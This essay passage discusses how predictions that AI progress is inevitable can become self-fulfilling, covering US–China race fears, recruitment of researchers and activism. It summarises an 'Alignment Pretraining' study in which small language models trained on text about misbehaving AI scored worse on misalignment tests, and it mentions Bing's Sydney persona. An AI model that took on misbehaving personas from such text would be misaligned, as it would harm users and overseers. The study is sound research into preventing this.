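People who call an outcome inevitable may help to cause it, because a government that feels sure its rival will build advanced robots has a reason to build them too. Mutual suspicion makes restraint look more foolish to both the United States and China. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on AI models could hand victory to Chinese rivals. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports that China suspects American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up.

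China has strong AI companies, and American leaders would have to deal with them even if nobody used the word "race" again. How companies act may matter more than how they describe the rivalry. Mowshowitz points out that when Anthropic races to the front to set a good example, it gives its rivals a reason to race as well.

The claim that a technology is inevitable can also help recruit people to build it. Drago coined the term "technocalvinism" after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born. He argues that people who believe a technology is coming anyway can build it without feeling to blame. Since few people can do this work well, persuading even some of them to join could speed it up. Nobody has measured how many researchers join for this reason, and the salaries would tempt many of them anyway.

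Hopelessness could make other people give up on politics or safety research, but frightening predictions don't always have that effect. Yudkowsky and Soares make one of the gloomiest forecasts, yet they are campaigning for a halt. Coxon's warning made people pay more attention. It probably helps that these warnings come with something people can do.

AI models might learn to misbehave from predictions that they will. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training fairly small language models on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about AI behaving badly made the models score worse on tests of misaligned behavior, while adding documents about AI behaving well cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later models could also imitate Bing's Sydney personality, which fits this finding.

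The experiment is good evidence that training text matters, but the models were much weaker than today's best. It also didn't isolate the effect of claims of inevitability, because text about evil robots includes novels in which people defeat them. Developers can filter the text or add better examples, so people don't need to stop discussing the danger.

The opposite mistake is telling people they are freer than they are, which was Dafoe's objection to the constructivists. Systems can strongly resist lasting change. In one example he gives, the economies of Germany and Japan returned to roughly their prewar growth paths within about a decade after the Second World War, despite enormous destruction. Campaigners who overlook such forces may spend years keeping a data center out of one county, only to see it open in the next. They might have achieved more by working on the rules for inspecting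 data centers everywhere.

Dafoe calls safety research a very good bet, even though companies would do some of it anyway, and wants more people to work on the problems that companies won't solve in time.
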